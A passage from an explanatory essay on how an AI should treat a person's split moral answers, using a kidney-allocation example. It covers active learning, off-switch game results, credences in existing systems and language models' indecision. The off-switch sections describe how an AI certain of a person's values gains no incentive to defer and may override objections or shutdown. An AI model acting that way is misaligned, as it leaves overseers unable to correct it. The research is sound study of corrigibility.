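If the participant is unsure and samples each answer from a credence of 0.7 in A, a majority of twenty-one answers will also favor A 97% of the time. An AI that treated this majority as a settled view would be far more certain than the person it is supposed to represent.

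Measuring the doubt precisely also takes many answers. If a person chooses A seven times out of ten, their long-run rate of choosing A could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%, a range that includes the 80% threshold in the stakes example. Distinguishing a rate of 70% from 80% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 80 independent answers. People would not want to answer the same kidney question that many times, and they would start repeating earlier answers from memory long before then.

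The AI could gain more by finding out why the answers differ. Suppose it thinks they are equally likely to reflect error around a settled view or steady doubt. It should then choose A, which has an expected advantage over B of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it could first learn which explanation was right, it would choose A for error and B for doubt, and its expected advantage over always choosing B would rise to 0.5. A question that revealed the right explanation would be worth up to 0.25 units. Asking the participant how confident they are and what their reasons were is more likely to reveal it than another forced choice.

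The AI could also ask about new pairs of patients. In active learning, a program uses earlier answers to choose the next question likely to be most informative. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested two such methods on simulated people who scored each option by adding up its weighted features. In one version, the people had fixed weights but made random errors when comparing the scores. The better method, a Bayesian one, learned their preferences more accurately than asking random questions did, even when the errors were large. In another version, the people drew new weights for each question, and active learning had almost no advantage over asking random questions.

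Keswani and colleagues also simulated people who replaced all their weights partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method overtook random questioning within about 20 comparisons after the change. With ten, active learning did no better than random questioning, and sometimes worse, because it had chosen its questions using answers that no longer applied.

The usefulness of active learning depends on why people's answers vary. But this result comes from simulations, and redrawing the weights models someone whose priorities keep shifting better than someone with one steady doubt.

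### Letting the person decide

An AI can also propose a decision and let the person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when this is worthwhile for an AI that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the plan or switch the robot off.

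Suppose the AI plans to give the kidney to A, and B will get it if anyone stops the plan. Compared with giving the kidney to B, the plan is worth 1 if the first view is right (probability 0.7) and −4 if the second is right (probability 0.3).

| What the AI does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Acts without asking | −0.50 |
| Stops | 0 |
| Defers to someone who knows which view is right and never errs | 0.70 |
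| Defers to someone who knows but errs 20% of the time | 0.32 |
| Defers to someone whose answer is a 70/30 draw, unrelated to which view is right | −0.35 |

In the fourth row, the person allows a good plan with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and mistakenly allows a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The value of deferring is therefore 0.56 × 1 − 0.06 × 4 = 0.32. Deferring is better than stopping as long as the person's error rate is below about 37%. If the whole split were noise, our participant would err 30% of the time, and deferring would still be worth 0.13.

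Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more favorable model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under the same logistic formula, a person who errs 20% of the time when the plan is worth 1 errs only 0.4% of the time when it is worth −4. Deferring is then worth about 0.56.

In the last row, by contrast, the answer has nothing to do with which view is right, so deferring just mixes acting and stopping at random. It can't be better than both always acting and always stopping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to lightning hitting the off switch. The same applies to a participant who is torn and draws each answer from a steady credence, because the draw gives the AI no information about which view is right.

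This does not mean an AI should exclude people who are in doubt. The calculation assumes that the participant would answer the real question as they answered the survey. But after hearing how much is at stake on each view, they might choose B every time. The AI could therefore ask how the participant wants it to handle their doubt, instead of asking for another verdict. People may also have a right to make a decision even if they make it inaccurately, and the game doesn't include this.

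Treating the split as noise can also be dangerous. Suppose an AI is certain that the participant favors A and that every choice of B is a mistake. Acting is then worth 1 and deferring only 0.7, because the participant would wrongly stop the plan 30% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI that is certain of a person's values has no reason to defer unless that person always chooses rationally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise warns that a robot that is too sure of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to let that person switch it off.

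An AI is sometimes right to dismiss a person's objections. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But the participant is an adult making a contested moral choice. If the AI mistakes their doubt for noise, it will dismiss objections that could correct its mistake.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the analysis to an AI that learns from people's choices. It shows that when the human sometimes errs, the AI will defer only if it is uncertain about what the human values. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, an AI that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while AIs that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. An ordinary reward model likewise keeps only a best estimate, because it gives each output a single score.

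Benavoli and colleagues also consider people who cannot tell two close options apart, or who have several values that conflict. They reach similar conclusions, but conflicting values can leave the robot unable to rank acting, stopping and deferring. They expect such a robot to defer more often, since several values are harder to learn than one. They also show that if asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain of the human's values never asks, even if the human is perfectly rational.

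Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a robot's uncertainty should match the evidence, rather than be as high as possible. In their simulations, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to accept correction but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. The AI should therefore treat both noise and doubt as possible explanations for our participant's split answers until it has a reason to rule one out.

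### Where existing systems get their credences

Researchers have built AI systems that act under moral uncertainty, but the credences have not come from one person's repeated answers. Ecoffet and Lehman, who tested their methods on simple simulated versions of the trolley problem, assume that a designer sets the credences in advance, perhaps from a survey. Takeshita and colleagues gave three moral theories equal credence because roughly equal shares of surveyed philosophers supported each one. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) used a latent class choice model, which sorts people into a few groups by their choices, and treated the groups' different moral preferences as the AI's moral uncertainty.

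In such a model, a 70/30 split can describe a divided group. The formula for expected choiceworthiness is the same as for one person with a credence of 0.7, but the reasons for using it differ. A person in doubt may want the AI to reduce the risk of a serious moral mistake. The members of a divided group may have no doubts, and the main question is how to treat the two sides fairly.

Szabo and Modgil start from population shares like these and adjust the credences to the circumstances. In their example, a robot in a burning hospital can save either a patient or a store of insulin that many people may need later. The robot has little time to predict the consequences of saving the insulin, so it gives utilitarianism less weight when evaluating that option. Under one of their formulas, the credence in utilitarianism drops from 0.6 to 0.13 for the insulin. It stays at 0.6 for the patient, because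 the consequences of that rescue are easy to evaluate.

The same theory can then have different weights for different actions, so the AI can reject an option that scores highest under every theory. In another version of the example, saving the insulin scores 1 and saving the patient scores 0 under one theory, while the scores are 4 and 3 under a second. The insulin scores higher under both. But if the theories have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient, the weighted totals are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, and the robot saves the patient.

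Szabo and Modgil argue that this result isn't necessarily a fault. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it isn't a good reason to overrule a unanimous verdict. An AI that can't predict how many years B would gain has reason to adjust its forecast, but not its credence that years of life matter morally. If it adjusts the forecast and uses the same moral credences for both patients, an option that every view prefers can't have a lower expected value.

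### Language models that rarely express indecision

Language models may hide a person's doubt by always giving a definite recommendation. Dickerson and colleagues, who found that models rarely chose the coin flip, also compared how much answers varied when that option was not available. They asked each model the same fourteen kidney questions 60 times. Among people, 17% of answers went against the majority, while the models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 6%.

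The human figure mostly measures how much people disagreed with one another, so it isn't a target for how often a model should change its answer to one person. The coin result is more relevant because the models could express indecision. Changing the wording made little difference, and the models rarely chose alternatives such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 answers from 132 people. Accuracy on questions with a coin option rose by 13 to 21 percentage points, and the models began to choose the coin. But more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they failed to flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

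These figures are not much better than chance. If people chose the coin 30% of the time, as in the first study by McElfresh and colleagues, and a model chose it at random, 70% of the model's coin flips would be in cases where the person had picked a patient. The models had learned that people are sometimes undecided, but little about when. Predicting this may also be partly impossible, because someone close to choosing the coin might choose it one day and a patient the next.

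The models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. A developer could test a current model by giving it a person's confidence ratings and reasons along with their choices, and checking whether it expresses indecision in the right cases. An AI can also represent doubt honestly while making a recommendation. For example, it could recommend B and explain that the participant usually favors A, but that a mistake would be more serious if years of life are what matters.

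### Present doubt or judgment on reflection

One could object that the AI shouldn't act on the participant's present credence. If the participant would decide after careful thought that dependents and waiting time matter most, their current 70/30 split may seem irrelevant. MacAskill and colleagues leave open the related question of whether their theory should use the credences people have or the ones they ought to have, given their evidence.

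Keswani and colleagues take the objection seriously in their larger kidney study. They say some participants may not have formed their preferences yet, and suggest showing those participants more scenarios and aligning the AI with the preferences that eventually emerge. They also argue that people will trust an AI less if it ignores legitimate changes in their moral views.

But the AI doesn't know what the participant would conclude after reflection. If their credence of 0.7 is a good forecast, there is a 70% chance that they would settle on the first view and a 30% chance that they would settle on the second. An AI that must act today then faces the same calculation as before, and B still has the higher expected value. The AI could do better only if it had evidence about the participant's eventual conclusion that they had not already taken into account.

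The objection is a stronger argument for waiting. If reflection would settle the question, an AI that waited could choose A when the participant settled on the first view and B when they settled on the second. This is worth 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 more than choosing B now, the same gain as deferring to someone who never errs. Waiting may not be possible if a kidney has to go to someone within hours, but it may be when a hospital is writing a policy for future patients.

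However, reflection may not produce a single answer. In the experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cited, an argument for the other side changed some people's minds. If the participant's conclusion would depend on which argument they heard last, the AI would be choosing that conclusion for them when it chose the order of the arguments.

Later answers aren't necessarily more reflective, since people may just be tired. Training methods can give more weight to recent answers, which suits people who have worked out what matters to them, or correct for noise, which suits people whose answers have become more random. Choices alone don't show which is happening, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

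The appeal to reflection is most convincing for answers that the participant would disown as soon as they saw the mistake. An AI can safely discard a choice of B that came from reading the columns the wrong way round. But when the participant understands both patients and still doesn't know which consideration matters more, an AI that appealed to reflection would replace their doubt with its own prediction, and could dismiss any objection as something they would give up after more thought. To guard against this, the AI should show the participant the predicted conclusion and the reasons for it, and let them reject it.
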